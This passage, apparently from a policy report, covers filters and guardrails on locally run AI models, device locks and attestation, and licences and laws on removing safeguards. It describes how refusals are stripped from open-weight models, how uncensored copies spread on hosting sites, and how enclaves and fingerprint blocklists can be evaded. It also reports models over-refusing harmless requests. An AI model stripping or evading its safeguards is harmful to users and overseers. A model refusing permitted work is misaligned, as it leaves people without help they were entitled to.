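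This restriction caused problems for some developers. In a 2025 thread, *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the developer of a news app wrote that the permissive setting had stopped the guardrail errors, but that the model often replied with an explanation of why it couldn't summarise the article, which the app couldn't reliably tell from a summary. An Apple engineer answered that software can detect refusals only with guided generation. The developer therefore had to choose between the looser filter and recognisable refusals, and ended up processing many articles twice.

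### Blocked news, camping tips and the capital of France

The complaints began while Apple was testing iOS 26 with developers in 2025. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer reported that the guardrails blocked mainstream political news and any article about a death. Another, building a camping assistant, got errors on more than half of their prompts, including questions about purifying water. A third found that the model didn't name the capital of France or any other real country they tried, though it answered for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. That fault was gone in the next test version.

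Small changes in wording could determine whether a request was blocked. A developer in *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3* could ask whether people in New York were friendly, but not whether people in Sweden were. Asking for the size of New York was also blocked, but asking for its area in square miles was not. Another developer got an app working by asking for a summary of "the text" instead of "the content".

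Apple apologised for the false alarms and asked for examples. In February 2026, it released a new model and improved guardrails with iOS 26.4, which were less likely to block harmless content, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*. Some developers reported the opposite. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, one wrote that an app that had worked well before the update now got an apology instead of an answer on almost every topic, even "MIT Innovation".

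Both accounts could be true. An apology in the model's own words looks like a trained refusal rather than a guardrail error, so Apple may have loosened the external filter while the new model became more likely to refuse. A later case fits this explanation. In *Foundation Models*, another forum thread, the maker of a health app reported that a test version of iOS 27 refused every request to summarise users' own glucose and menstrual data. The requests passed the guardrails but the model itself refused them, so the permissive setting made no difference. Neither a nurse using such an app nor its developer would have a setting that could prevent these refusals.

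A filter's behaviour can change without the developer doing anything. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer noticed new guardrail errors on old requests around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple lists no new model for that version, so it may have updated the guardrails separately, or something else may have changed. Google, by comparison, promises its cloud customers that it won't make such changes to the adjustable filter.

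These posts can't establish how often the guardrails are wrong. Developers come to a forum when something has broken, many of them were using test software, and "more than half" is one person's impression of one app. Apple also gives no numbers to support its claim of improvement. Someone could settle much of this by running the same few hundred harmless requests on each version of the system and counting guardrail errors and refusals separately.

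### The floor covers only the supplied model

Apple's guardrails are part of Apple's model, but since June 2026 developers have been able to use the same programming tools with any language model, whether it runs on a server or on the device. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* mentions Claude and Gemini as examples of cloud models. Nothing in that announcement extends the guardrails to other companies' models, so the developer presumably has to supply any filter.

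Windows developers can also choose another model, including an open-weight one. Microsoft's guidance recommends content filters for these models. The "not available" level therefore limits what an app can get from Phi Silica, but not what it can get from other models on the same PC.

False alarms give developers a reason to switch to another model. One developer who complained about iOS 26.4 was already sending the affected requests to a different model. Another, who had tested an app on their own journal, considered using a downloaded model as a fallback after the guardrails blocked a passage about a violent crime against a friend. Both had legitimate uses that a slightly looser filter might have allowed. Once developers replace Apple's model, Apple's minimum filter no longer protects their users.

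The built-in filter is still useful to a person who wants protection and uses the apps that came with the device. It is already installed, and apps that rely on it start with a moderate level of filtering instead of none. The filter does very little to stop someone who intends harm, because that person would be unlikely to choose a filtered 3-billion-parameter model when larger unfiltered models are free.

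### Settings held by a parent, school or employer

A school can limit which AI models its pupils use by restricting the apps on their devices. On a "supervised" iPad, Apple's term for one that an organisation manages closely, an administrator can block particular apps or allow only those on a list. Apps that aren't allowed disappear from the home screen, according to *configure the restrictions library item*, a guide from Iru, which sells device-management software. The restriction also covers apps from alternative app stores in the European Union.

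Administrators can also control some of Apple's own AI features. BlackBerry's *iOS and iPadOS* lists switches for summaries of transcribed notes and for visual intelligence, among others. An employer can also require staff to sign in to its own account with an outside AI provider to use that provider's service. These controls switch an app, feature or account on or off, but they don't set how strictly a permitted app filters its model. A school that approves a tutoring app therefore still depends on the filter level the developer chose.

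On a school laptop, the administrator has to choose carefully which programs to approve. The operating system starts the program that runs a model, and the program opens the model's weights as a data file. If the school approves a runtime that can open any model, a pupil can load an uncensored one as easily as the one the teacher chose. Approving a single app with a fixed model and filter is much safer, provided that the pupil can't edit its files. The administrator also has to consider the web browser, because a web page can connect to a chatbot elsewhere, and some pages can run a small model inside the browser.

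A parent can do the same on a smaller scale by giving the child an account that can't install programs and keeping the administrator's password. This works as long as the child doesn't know the password and can't use another device. It probably works better for a nine-year-old who types an innocent question and isn't trying to get around the filter than for a determined teenager, who may well have a friend with an unrestricted laptop.

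An adult can also choose to let somebody else hold the setting. A person who has been through a crisis could ask a trusted friend to set the filter and keep the password. To loosen it on a bad night, they would have to phone the friend, and the call might help more than the filter does. Unlike a child or an employee, the user has agreed to the restriction beforehand, but they need a way to end the arrangement if the friendship breaks down.

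An employer's lock can make a nurse's work harder. If the hospital's filter blocks her question about doses and she can't change it, she may type the question into her own phone, perhaps with details of a patient. The hospital would then have lost control of that information.

### Filters for nude pictures

Nudity detection is the best-known filter that someone else can control on a personal phone. Apple introduced its version, Communication Safety, in 2021. If a parent turns it on, the child's phone checks pictures in the Messages app, blurs those that seem to show nudity, warns the child and offers help. Apple doesn't receive the pictures. The company later extended the checks to other features and let outside developers use the detector in their apps.

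Such a detector has one advantage over guardrails because it examines the picture, not the model. It can blur a nude photograph, an image from a cloud service and the output of a locally run generator in the same way. But it checks only pictures in apps that use it, so a program that displays its own pictures can avoid it by not calling it.

Phone makers can close that gap by building the filter into the system, between the camera or the app and the screen. In 2025 the Finnish company HMD launched a children's phone in Britain with this kind of nudity filter, and advertised that a child couldn't remove it. That December, the British government said it wanted to use on-device detection to make it impossible for children in the UK to take, share or view nude images.

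A filter that nobody can remove has to be more accurate than one that only warns. Suppose that a child sees 3,000 pictures a year on a phone, 6 of them nude, and that the detector catches 95% of nudes and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures (invented numbers). It would flag about 6 nudes and 30 harmless pictures, such as beach photographs. Across ten million children, it would wrongly flag 300 million pictures a year. If the phone only blurs flagged pictures, the child can reveal each harmless one with a tap. If it blocks them, the child loses those 30 pictures, and a teenager with a rash may be unable to photograph it for a doctor.

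A count of blocked pictures wouldn't show whether the filter protects children, since most of the blocks could be mistakes and a child whose picture was blocked might send it from another device. Better evidence would come from comparing similar families with and without the filter to see whether fewer children with it had been pressured to send a picture.

Supporters of such filters have a strong argument for blocking a picture before a child can take it. The picture then can't reach a blackmailer or become training material for the add-on models that offenders build from pictures of real victims, and nobody has to find and delete it. The check can happen entirely on the phone, so no company has to read anyone's messages. Children aren't in a good position to remove the filter, so it doesn't need to resist an expert.

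Critics worry that once every phone has a filter its owner can't remove, a government could ask for more categories to be blocked, and the owner might not be able to check what the filter blocks. If all phones had to have the filter on by default, adults would have to prove their age to turn it off. Alerting parents can also put some children at risk. Apple first planned in 2021 to alert parents when a younger child viewed a flagged picture, but it dropped the alerts before release after critics warned that they could expose gay and transgender children to abuse at home.

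Extending the idea from pictures to text would be much more intrusive. To catch a dangerous answer from any model, the system would have to scan all the text on the screen, including private letters and medical records. It would also make the same errors as guard models when classifying that text.

### Signed software

A filter that the user can't remove needs hardware that refuses to start a modified system. Manufacturers do this with digital signatures. The manufacturer runs each approved program through a hash function, which turns it into a short number h, a kind of fingerprint. Any change to the program almost certainly changes h. The manufacturer then uses a secret number d to compute a signature, and the device checks it with two public numbers, e and n. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the two steps are:

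signature = h^d mod n

valid if signature^e mod n = h

"Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. In a toy example, n is 33, e is 3, d is 7 and the fingerprint is 4. The signature is the remainder of 4^7 = 16,384 divided by 33, which is 16. The device computes 16^3 = 4,096, finds a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint, and starts the program. If someone has removed the filter and the fingerprint is now 5, the numbers don't match and the device doesn't start the program. Real values of n have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out d from the public numbers in practice.

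At startup, a small program stored permanently in the chip checks the next program, which checks the one after it, until the whole operating system is running. The system can then apply the same test to apps. These checks give good assurance that the filter is the one the manufacturer approved, but not that it is accurate. They also cover only programs unless somebody extends them to data, so an approved app that opens any model file will open an uncensored one.

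### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip with its own memory and keys, which the main operating system can't read. A company that wanted to sell a locally run model with a fixed filter could encrypt the weights and let only the enclave, or software the enclave has approved, decrypt them. The device's owner could then use the model without having a decrypted copy of it.

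The company would still need to know that it was sending the key to a device with the filter in place. Remote attestation is a way for a device to prove what software it has started:

1. The chip begins with an empty record r. Before each program starts, the chip updates the record with r ← H(r, H(program)), where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program and on their order.
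2. The company's server sends the device a random number that it has never used before, so that the device can't replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs r and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it. The manufacturer has certified that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The server checks the signature and the certificate, and compares r with a list of values for approved software.
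5. If everything matches, the server sends the key for the weights in a form that only this chip can use.

If the owner swaps the filter for another program, r changes and the server withholds the key. But the proof covers only the software the device started, so r stays the same if someone later exploits a flaw in the approved software. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, and an owner with physical access to the chip can keep trying indefinitely. If one owner succeeds and publishes the decrypted weights, others can run the model without the filter.

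### Why a general-purpose computer escapes

Attestation works only if the device needs something from the party that checks it. A device running an open-weight model doesn't, because the weights are already on the disk in readable form and no server has to approve them before the runtime starts. Encrypting the next version wouldn't affect the copies people already have, and a model that runs only in approved enclaves is no longer open-weight.

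The owner of an ordinary PC can usually also turn off the signature check at startup or install a different operating system. Many people do this for reasons unrelated to AI, such as keeping an old laptop useful after its manufacturer stops updating it.

A government could in principle require chips that block forbidden models, but the chips would have to identify them. A list of forbidden file fingerprints would be easy to evade, because changing one of a model's billions of numbers gives the file a new fingerprint. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but someone would have to approve every clinic's fine-tuned model and every student's experiment. A chip also can't easily detect that it is running a language model, because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which video games and weather forecasts also require. The rule would not cover computers people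 already own.

Hardware can keep a filter in place on a child's phone or a school tablet, where the device's owner wants the lock and the user has little expertise. Someone who intends harm can avoid the lock by buying an ordinary computer.

### Who pays for the lock

Attestation has legitimate uses. A hospital can refuse to send records to a laptop that has started tampered software, which also benefits the laptop's user if a virus did the tampering. The objection is to requiring it for everyday activities. A certified key can identify a device each time it attests, so several services could combine their records to track one person. Designers can reduce this risk with signatures that prove only that the chip belongs to a large group, or with an intermediary that issues temporary keys, but the service still learns something about what software the person runs.

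The owner's loss of control is harder to prevent through better design, because the lock exists to give someone else control of the device. Whoever keeps the list of approved software decides whether an independent operating system, a repair or a screen reader for blind users counts as tampering. Hartford objects that a computer should do what its owner wants. That objection is strongest against a lock imposed on every adult, and much weaker when a parent owns the phone and chooses the lock for a child.

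## What do hosts, licences and laws require of someone who removes a safeguard?

An adult who owns an ordinary computer can remove a safeguard without asking anyone, but may still break a licence, a hosting site's rules or the law. Which rules apply depends largely on whether they privately change a filter, privately alter a model's weights, publish the altered model, or sell access to it. Private changes are rarely illegal in themselves, and few people could detect them. More rules apply to publishing and selling because they affect other people.

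### What the licence allows

Google released Gemma 3, one of the models in the Financial Times' tests, under its own terms of use, which forbid attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. The terms also apply to altered copies, and anyone who distributes a copy must pass on the restrictions.

The wording fits an external filter better than trained refusals. But the same entry forbids deliberately making the model violate the other entries on the list, which someone who removes its refusals may well be trying to do. The clause does not exempt private use. Meta's policy for Llama 3.3 is broader. It forbids removing "safety measures" or helping someone else to do so, which, read literally, would cover the newspaper's ten-minute test.

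Many other open-weight models come with a permissive licence, usually MIT or Apache 2.0. Both let anyone alter a model, publish the result and charge for it, provided they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires a note on any changed files. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 and, in a short usage policy, asks people to obey the law. Google switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in 2026, so the programmer who says he removed that model's safeguards within 90 minutes would not have breached its licence by doing so.

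Neither Google nor Meta is publicly known to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals. When the Financial Times asked about the newspaper's tests, Google called the removal method "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to its checks before release, according to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*. Google's quoted reply doesn't mention the licence, and Meta declined to comment.

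A lawsuit would also be difficult, because Google would have to rely on copyright or a contract. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process sets them and copyright normally requires a human author. A contract binds only people who accepted it, and someone who downloads a compressed copy from a stranger's page may never have seen Google's terms. Even if Google won, the court's order might remove only one person's copy. The clause probably matters most to companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, which would rather choose a model whose licence allows their intended use.

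### What hosting sites remove

A hosting site can act faster than a court because it only has to delete a page. Hugging Face's content policy has long prohibited unlawful material and code meant to damage or break into computers. GitHub allows security tools that can be used for both attack and defence, but not projects that promote making fake intimate pictures of people without their consent. Hosts can also limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited by WXXI News.

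Applying such rules to uncensored models is harder, because the same model can write malware or a poisoning scene for a novel. A host can judge how someone advertises a model much more easily than how people will use it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others without safeguards remained. He questions whether the company is following its own policy.

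Removing a model from its maker's page usually leaves other people's copies in place. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 such copies under other names. If Hugging Face closed that account, the copies would stay up. Compressing a model also changes its file, so the host can't find compressed copies by searching for files identical to the original.

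One account that specialised in repackaging models had published 936 compressed copies when 10a Labs collected its data. The account's profile and models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of those models are still in circulation. Some are on other sites or private disks, which Hugging Face doesn't control.

Three accounts produced about half of the compressed copies of uncensored models, so a host would remove more by acting against the people who repackage models than against those who make them. But this would also remove many ordinary models. One of the three accounts had published more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of them as repackaged uncensored models. Deleting individual pages would avoid this problem, but someone would have to keep looking for new ones. The developer of the best-known program for removing safeguards told NPR that he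 is working to keep it available if hosting sites start deleting altered models.

Taking down an uncensored model may still keep it from people who aren't looking very hard. Someone who would have found it near the top of a search might settle for an ordinary model instead.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates people who supply AI or use it at work. It treats the four acts very differently:

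| What someone does | How the AI Act treats it |
|---|---|
| Changes a filter at home | Exempts purely personal use |
| Alters weights at home for their own use | Exempts purely personal use |
| Publishes an altered model free under an open-source licence | Exempts most such releases, but not from its bans or its transparency rules |
| Sells access to an altered model | Applies the rules for AI systems offered in the EU, wherever the seller is based |

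The Act's personal exemption covers a novelist who writes for fun, but not a nurse who uses an altered model in a clinic, because she or her employer is using AI professionally. The Act has no general rule against switching off a filter at work either, but a medical tool may count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A developer has to document such a model and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer also has to test it and reduce the risks. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation but not from the duties on systemic risk.

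Someone who alters a model can become responsible for these duties, but only if the change is large. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold for computing power used in the change at a third of that used to train the original model. If the person can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

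Refusal removal falls far below these limits. Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 GPU hours to alter GLM-5.3, one of the largest open-weight models. If each processor did 10^15 operations a second, a generous assumption, the total was:

2,200 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^21 operations

This is about a quarter of the lower limit and one four-hundredth of the higher one. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much someone has added to a model's abilities, but it is a poor measure of how much protection they have removed. A person could therefore remove nearly all of a model's refusals without taking on any of a provider's duties.

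The Irish Times points out that the original developer can do little about an altered copy, which complicates regulation at the point of development. But a developer with duties on systemic risk can test, before release, what the model does once its refusals are removed.

From 2 December 2026, amendments to the Act ban AI that generates intimate imagery of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The bans are most obviously aimed at apps sold for "undressing" people in photographs. A general image model without its filter is harder to classify, because it can make landscapes as well as such pictures. But a business that removed the filter before selling the model could hardly claim to have taken reasonable precautions. Breaking one of the Act's bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

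Because the AI Act exempts personal use, criminal law has to deal with a person who makes such pictures at home. A 2011 EU directive requires member states to criminalise child abuse imagery, including realistic images of children who don't exist. But it lets states exempt images of children who don't exist if someone makes them only for private use, uses no pictures of real children and creates no risk that the images will spread. The EU has been negotiating a replacement for this directive since 2024. For adults, a 2024 directive requires states to criminalise sharing manipulated intimate pictures without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm.

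### UK offences that cover the tool

British law has long made it a crime to create an indecent image of a child that looks like a photograph, whatever program is used. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would also make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an "image-generator" for child sexual abuse, even if the police found no finished images. The maximum sentence would be five years. The definition includes electronic information as well as programs, so it should cover the small add-on models that offenders train and exchange.

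The definition depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. A painter who switches off a safety checker to make nude reference pictures hasn't adapted the program for abuse imagery, although a prosecutor might argue that someone who switches it off to make abuse imagery has. In November 2025, the government proposed letting authorised testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, check whether models can produce this material. Without permission, the testers could commit a crime by trying.

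The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This applies even if nobody shares the image, so running the model at home is no defence.

No comparable British offence covers removing a language model's refusals, but older laws could apply to what people do with the result. The Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A person who publishes an altered model and advertises it for hacking could be at risk, though someone who publishes it for writing fiction probably isn't. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a model's answer about explosives. Under both laws, whether someone commits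 an offence with the same file can depend on their purpose, knowledge or excuse.

### US federal and state law

US law similarly deals with harmful output more than with missing safeguards. Federal law covers AI-made sexual imagery of children if it is obscene or looks like a photograph of a real child, and most states have their own laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures, real or fake, of an identifiable person without consent. Since May 2026, it has also required websites to remove such pictures, though not the models that made them, within 48 hours of a valid request.

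The Constitution may protect some private use. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of making obscene pictures of children with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. The man still faced charges for producing the pictures and sending one or more to a minor, and the government appealed the dismissal. The 1969 decision doesn't protect possession of abuse images of real children.

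In late April 2026, House members watched researchers demonstrate language models altered to remove their refusals, and Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that it was "frightening" how readily available they were. Months later, there was still no federal policy requiring developers to build in particular safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

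The Combating Terrorism Center notes that an executive order of 2 June 2026 required US agencies to adopt a voluntary scheme by 1 August. The framework that the administration then introduced lets the biggest American developers give the government new models for a safety check before release. Gizmodo reports that the government hasn't published what the check involves and that the framework exempts all open-source models. It therefore doesn't cover the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

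State laws on advanced AI target large developers. Most duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals, or a small business that sells the modified model, wouldn't have those duties.

In 2024, California's legislature had passed a broader bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care that altered versions of their largest models didn't cause catastrophic harm. Supporters thought this would make developers consider tampering before they published weights. Opponents answered that nobody can control a model after release, so the only safe response would be not to publish one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

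### The argument over restricting open models

In July 2026, the debate moved from altered copies to the original models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, which here means training their own models on the answers of American ones.

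Technology companies responded with an open letter on 24 July. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* counted 25 signatories at first and 77 a few days later, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270. OpenAI signed, but a week before the letter its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that the US needn't ban open models because agencies could create enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies avoid the Chinese ones.

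Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. It admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', outsiders can find flaws in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

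Anthropic didn't sign. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks that danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and on large-scale distillation.

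Amodei wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to limit misuse. He counters the letter's argument about defenders with an example from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years. He would leave less capable models alone, and admits that the tests would have to be global to work, which requires China's agreement.

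Both sides oppose a general ban and accept that nobody can recall released weights, but they differ over how much evidence should come before a restriction. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible for a product that its maker can withdraw, but a developer can't withdraw an open model. However, there is still no public record of an attack traced to a locally run language model, and a badly designed test could keep useful models from hospitals and security teams because of dangers that never materialise. The case for Amodei's proposal is stronger for biological weapons, where one failure could kill a great many people, than for insults or violent fiction.

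The tests would also have to include a version of the model without refusals, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. Otherwise a developer could pass with a model that refuses every dangerous question, even if someone could remove those refusals within minutes of its release. Neither the letter nor the reply discusses what someone who removes the refusals should have to do.

### A company that sells models without refusals

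In September 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3. Customers use it through a web page or connect their own programs to it. The company advertises it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, tasks that other models often refuse.

A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the service's models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't make pictures or videos. For everything else, customers can set up a moderation layer with their own rules. SC Media reports that the company is also working on preventing violence.

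Someone who has been through a crisis might therefore be safer with this service than with an uncensored model at home, which may have no mandatory safeguards. The nurse could get answers about most medical subjects, though a self-harm filter might block some questions about overdoses. Without robust identity checks, a person planning a fraud could also open an account and leave the moderation layer empty.

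Suppose a software company builds a homework app on the service without setting any moderation rules, and the app gives a pupil instructions for a dangerous stunt. At least three businesses contributed to that result. Zhipu published the weights, the start-up removed the refusals and ran the model, and the software company chose the model for a children's app without adding a filter. The start-up may argue that moderation was the software company's job, and the software company may argue that it relied on the start-up.

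If the start-up offers the app in the EU, the AI Act's bans would apply to the system it sells, though its alteration is probably too small to make it the provider of a new general-purpose model. New EU rules on defective products, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They also treat a business as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it. An injured pupil's family could argue that removing the refusals was such a modification. The rules exclude open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gave away the same altered model would be in a different position. In the United States, a court would have to apply ordinary state law on negligence and defective products, with few earlier cases to guide it.

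The Combating Terrorism Center wants obligations that extend along the supply chain to companies that run altered models for others. These companies are much easier to regulate than people with laptops because they have an address, take payments and can see the requests. They could check who their security customers are, keep records and require a moderation level for apps aimed at children. Strict rules would lead some customers to run free copies themselves, but they would need hardware that can run GLM-5.3 or have to settle for a smaller model.

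## How should a filter that stays under the user's control be designed?

An adult who owns an ordinary computer can always remove the filter from a model running on it, so a good design has to make the filter worth keeping. It should suit people who want protection, and people like the nurse who would accept a filter that rarely got in the way. It can't do much to stop someone who intends harm.

Few studies have examined how people use filters on local AI models. Most of the useful evidence comes from social media and home broadband, where filters hide things that other people made. A chatbot's filter withholds an answer the user asked for, so users are more likely to notice and object.

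### On by default

From late 2013, Britain's four biggest internet providers asked customers whether they wanted a family filter, with "yes" ticked by default. ISPreview (2015) reports that customers could then choose categories to block, such as self-harm, pornography and dating.

Most new customers declined the filter. According to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’*, only 4% of Virgin Media's new customers took it, along with 5% of BT's and 8% of Sky's. TalkTalk, which had offered a similar service since 2011, reached 36%. A ticked box apparently has little effect when people have to look at the question anyway.

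More people seem to use a filter if it turns on when they don't answer whether they want it. In 2015, 30% to 40% of Sky's broadband customers had the filter on, compared with 14% at TalkTalk, 12% at Virgin Media and 6% at BT, according to the BBC's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom*. Sky switched the filter on even if a customer ignored the question, which the BBC thinks likely explains the difference, though the companies' customers may also have differed in other ways.

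Many households have no children, so low take-up doesn't necessarily mean the filters were bad. Half of parents preferred to talk to their children about the internet, and four in ten trusted them to be responsible. Of those who had adopted a filter, 97% called it useful, though anyone who hated it had probably switched it off.

Members of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, also rarely changed the default. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 100,000 members each. In the first, the site hid some offensive comments and offered a switch to show them. Members used the switch less than 1% of the times it appeared. In the second, a stronger filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, with no significant change in how often members visited or how much they wrote.

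A default filter therefore needn't drive people away. But a chatbot's designer should expect people to override the filter far more than 1% of the time, because the nurse notices at once when her question gets no answer, while Nextdoor's members probably didn't miss a rude comment they had never seen.

Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine out of ten teenagers on Instagram stayed on the default content setting. They need a parent's permission to loosen it, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the default from the effect of that requirement.

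The fact that users keep a safety setting on doesn't prove that it works. TIME (2025) reported a study by child advocacy groups in which nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months. Meta disputed the study, calling it biased.

On balance, a local AI program should turn its filter on by default and make the setting easy to find. The default mainly helps parents who want protection but never open the settings. The middle level is a reasonable starting point, because a strict one would raise many false alarms before the user had any reason to value the filter. Ding and colleagues likewise suggest their middle threshold when nobody has specified a level.

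### Separate levels that people can understand

Separate levels for each category help people like the nurse, who might otherwise switch off the whole filter because of one kind of false alarm. Clear labels matter as much as the number of settings. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 24 people to try four controls on a simulated feed: an on/off switch, a word filter and two kinds of slider. Some found the switch too extreme. Many liked the extra control the sliders gave them but couldn't tell what "toxicity" meant or why one insult counted as worse than another. One participant saw so little difference between neighbouring levels that he thought three would be enough instead of five.

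Examples of what each level removes helped people understand the sliders, but one participant pointed out that the examples would also force users to look at what they wanted to avoid. A program could describe each level in a sentence and show examples only on request. That would be kinder to someone who has been through a crisis and is adjusting the self-harm setting.

Categories can also overlap. One participant wondered what would happen if she allowed name-calling but blocked misogyny, since a comment could be both. The nurse has the same problem with the paracetamol question, which concerns both medicine and self-harm. If the filter applies the stricter category, her medical exception has no effect, but if it applies the exception, it might let through an answer that encourages an overdose.

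The program therefore needs a narrow exception, such as one that allows factual information about doses but not encouragement of self-harm or help with it. OpenAI advises people who write policies for its guard model to specify which rule takes priority. A program could also point out possible conflicts. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps people write filters for social media. When one participant who already had a filter for antisemitism added one for xenophobia, the chatbot asked whether the new filter should revise the old one.

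Few people will want to set a dozen sliders. One of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed said he used social media when he was tired after work and wouldn't bother. Another suggested a single main slider, with a search box for topics that need a different level. This seems best for a home program, because the parent can set one level and the nurse can add her exception.

FlexGuard could support this design if the software looked up a separate threshold for each category. But FlexGuard assigns only one category to each text and has no category for self-harm.

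The evidence for separate levels is mostly about what people say they want. Jhaver and colleagues deliberately chose people likely to benefit from such controls. The sessions lasted about 80 minutes, so they don't show whether anyone would still be using the settings a month later.

### A reason for each block, and permission for one item

When a filter blocks something, its message should give the category, level and rule involved, and say whether the question or the answer triggered the block. The user can then tell whether the block was a false alarm and which setting would fix it. Stable Diffusion's safety checker showed a black square in place of a blocked image, so users had to guess the reason.

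OpenAI's guide shows how to get such a message from a guard model. Each rule in the policy has a number, and the model is told to return a verdict, the numbers of any rules broken and an explanation of one or two sentences. OpenAI says that asking for an explanation also makes the model reason more carefully. But this takes longer, and a plausible explanation may not be the real cause of the verdict. A filter that produces only a score can still report the category and how far the score was above the threshold.

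The message should then offer an option between accepting the block and turning off the filter. For an adult, this could be a button that shows the blocked answer once, so the nurse gets her answer and the filter stays on for the next question. If she keeps approving the same kind of answer, the program could offer to add a lasting exception for it.

People who have been targets of abuse want similar controls. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. Over three rounds, the activists suggested features for filters on Instagram, rated them and then divided a limited number of points among them. For four of the five parts of the app they considered most important, their top choice was being able to decide whether detected hate speech is removed, blurred, hidden behind a warning or put in a folder to review later.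 The power to reverse individual decisions came third for comments.

The researchers had suggested the top choice as an example, which may have made it more popular. The activists were also rating hypothetical features, so the study can't show how often they would reveal a blurred message. Still, many of Jhaver and colleagues' participants avoided strict filters because they feared missing something important, so people may be willing to keep a stricter level if they can recover blocked items.

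A "show once" button is a bad idea for self-harm content if the user wants protection in their worst moments, because it lets them bypass the filter when they most need it. The program should let them remove the button from that category in advance. On a child's account, pressing the button should send a parent a request for approval instead.

### A password and a waiting period

A parent or trusted friend can hold the password for loosening a filter. Tightening it should need no password, since neither a child who wants more protection nor an adult in distress should have to ask for it.

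Online gambling sites in Britain already make it easier to lower a deposit limit than to raise one. They have to apply a lower limit as soon as they can, but a customer who wants a higher one has to wait at least 24 hours. People can also exclude themselves from all licensed gambling sites for six months or longer. Those who do so have already decided to cut down, so a later fall in their gambling doesn't prove that the exclusion caused it.

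A filter could wait a day before loosening its limits on a category. This would help someone who sets a strict level while well and may want to undo it on a bad night. During the wait, the program could show a crisis line and a friend's number.

The argument for a delay is that suicidal crises often pass and even a small obstacle can matter. After Britain limited the size of paracetamol packs in 1998, deaths from paracetamol overdose fell, even though people could still buy packs from several shops. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall the limit caused.

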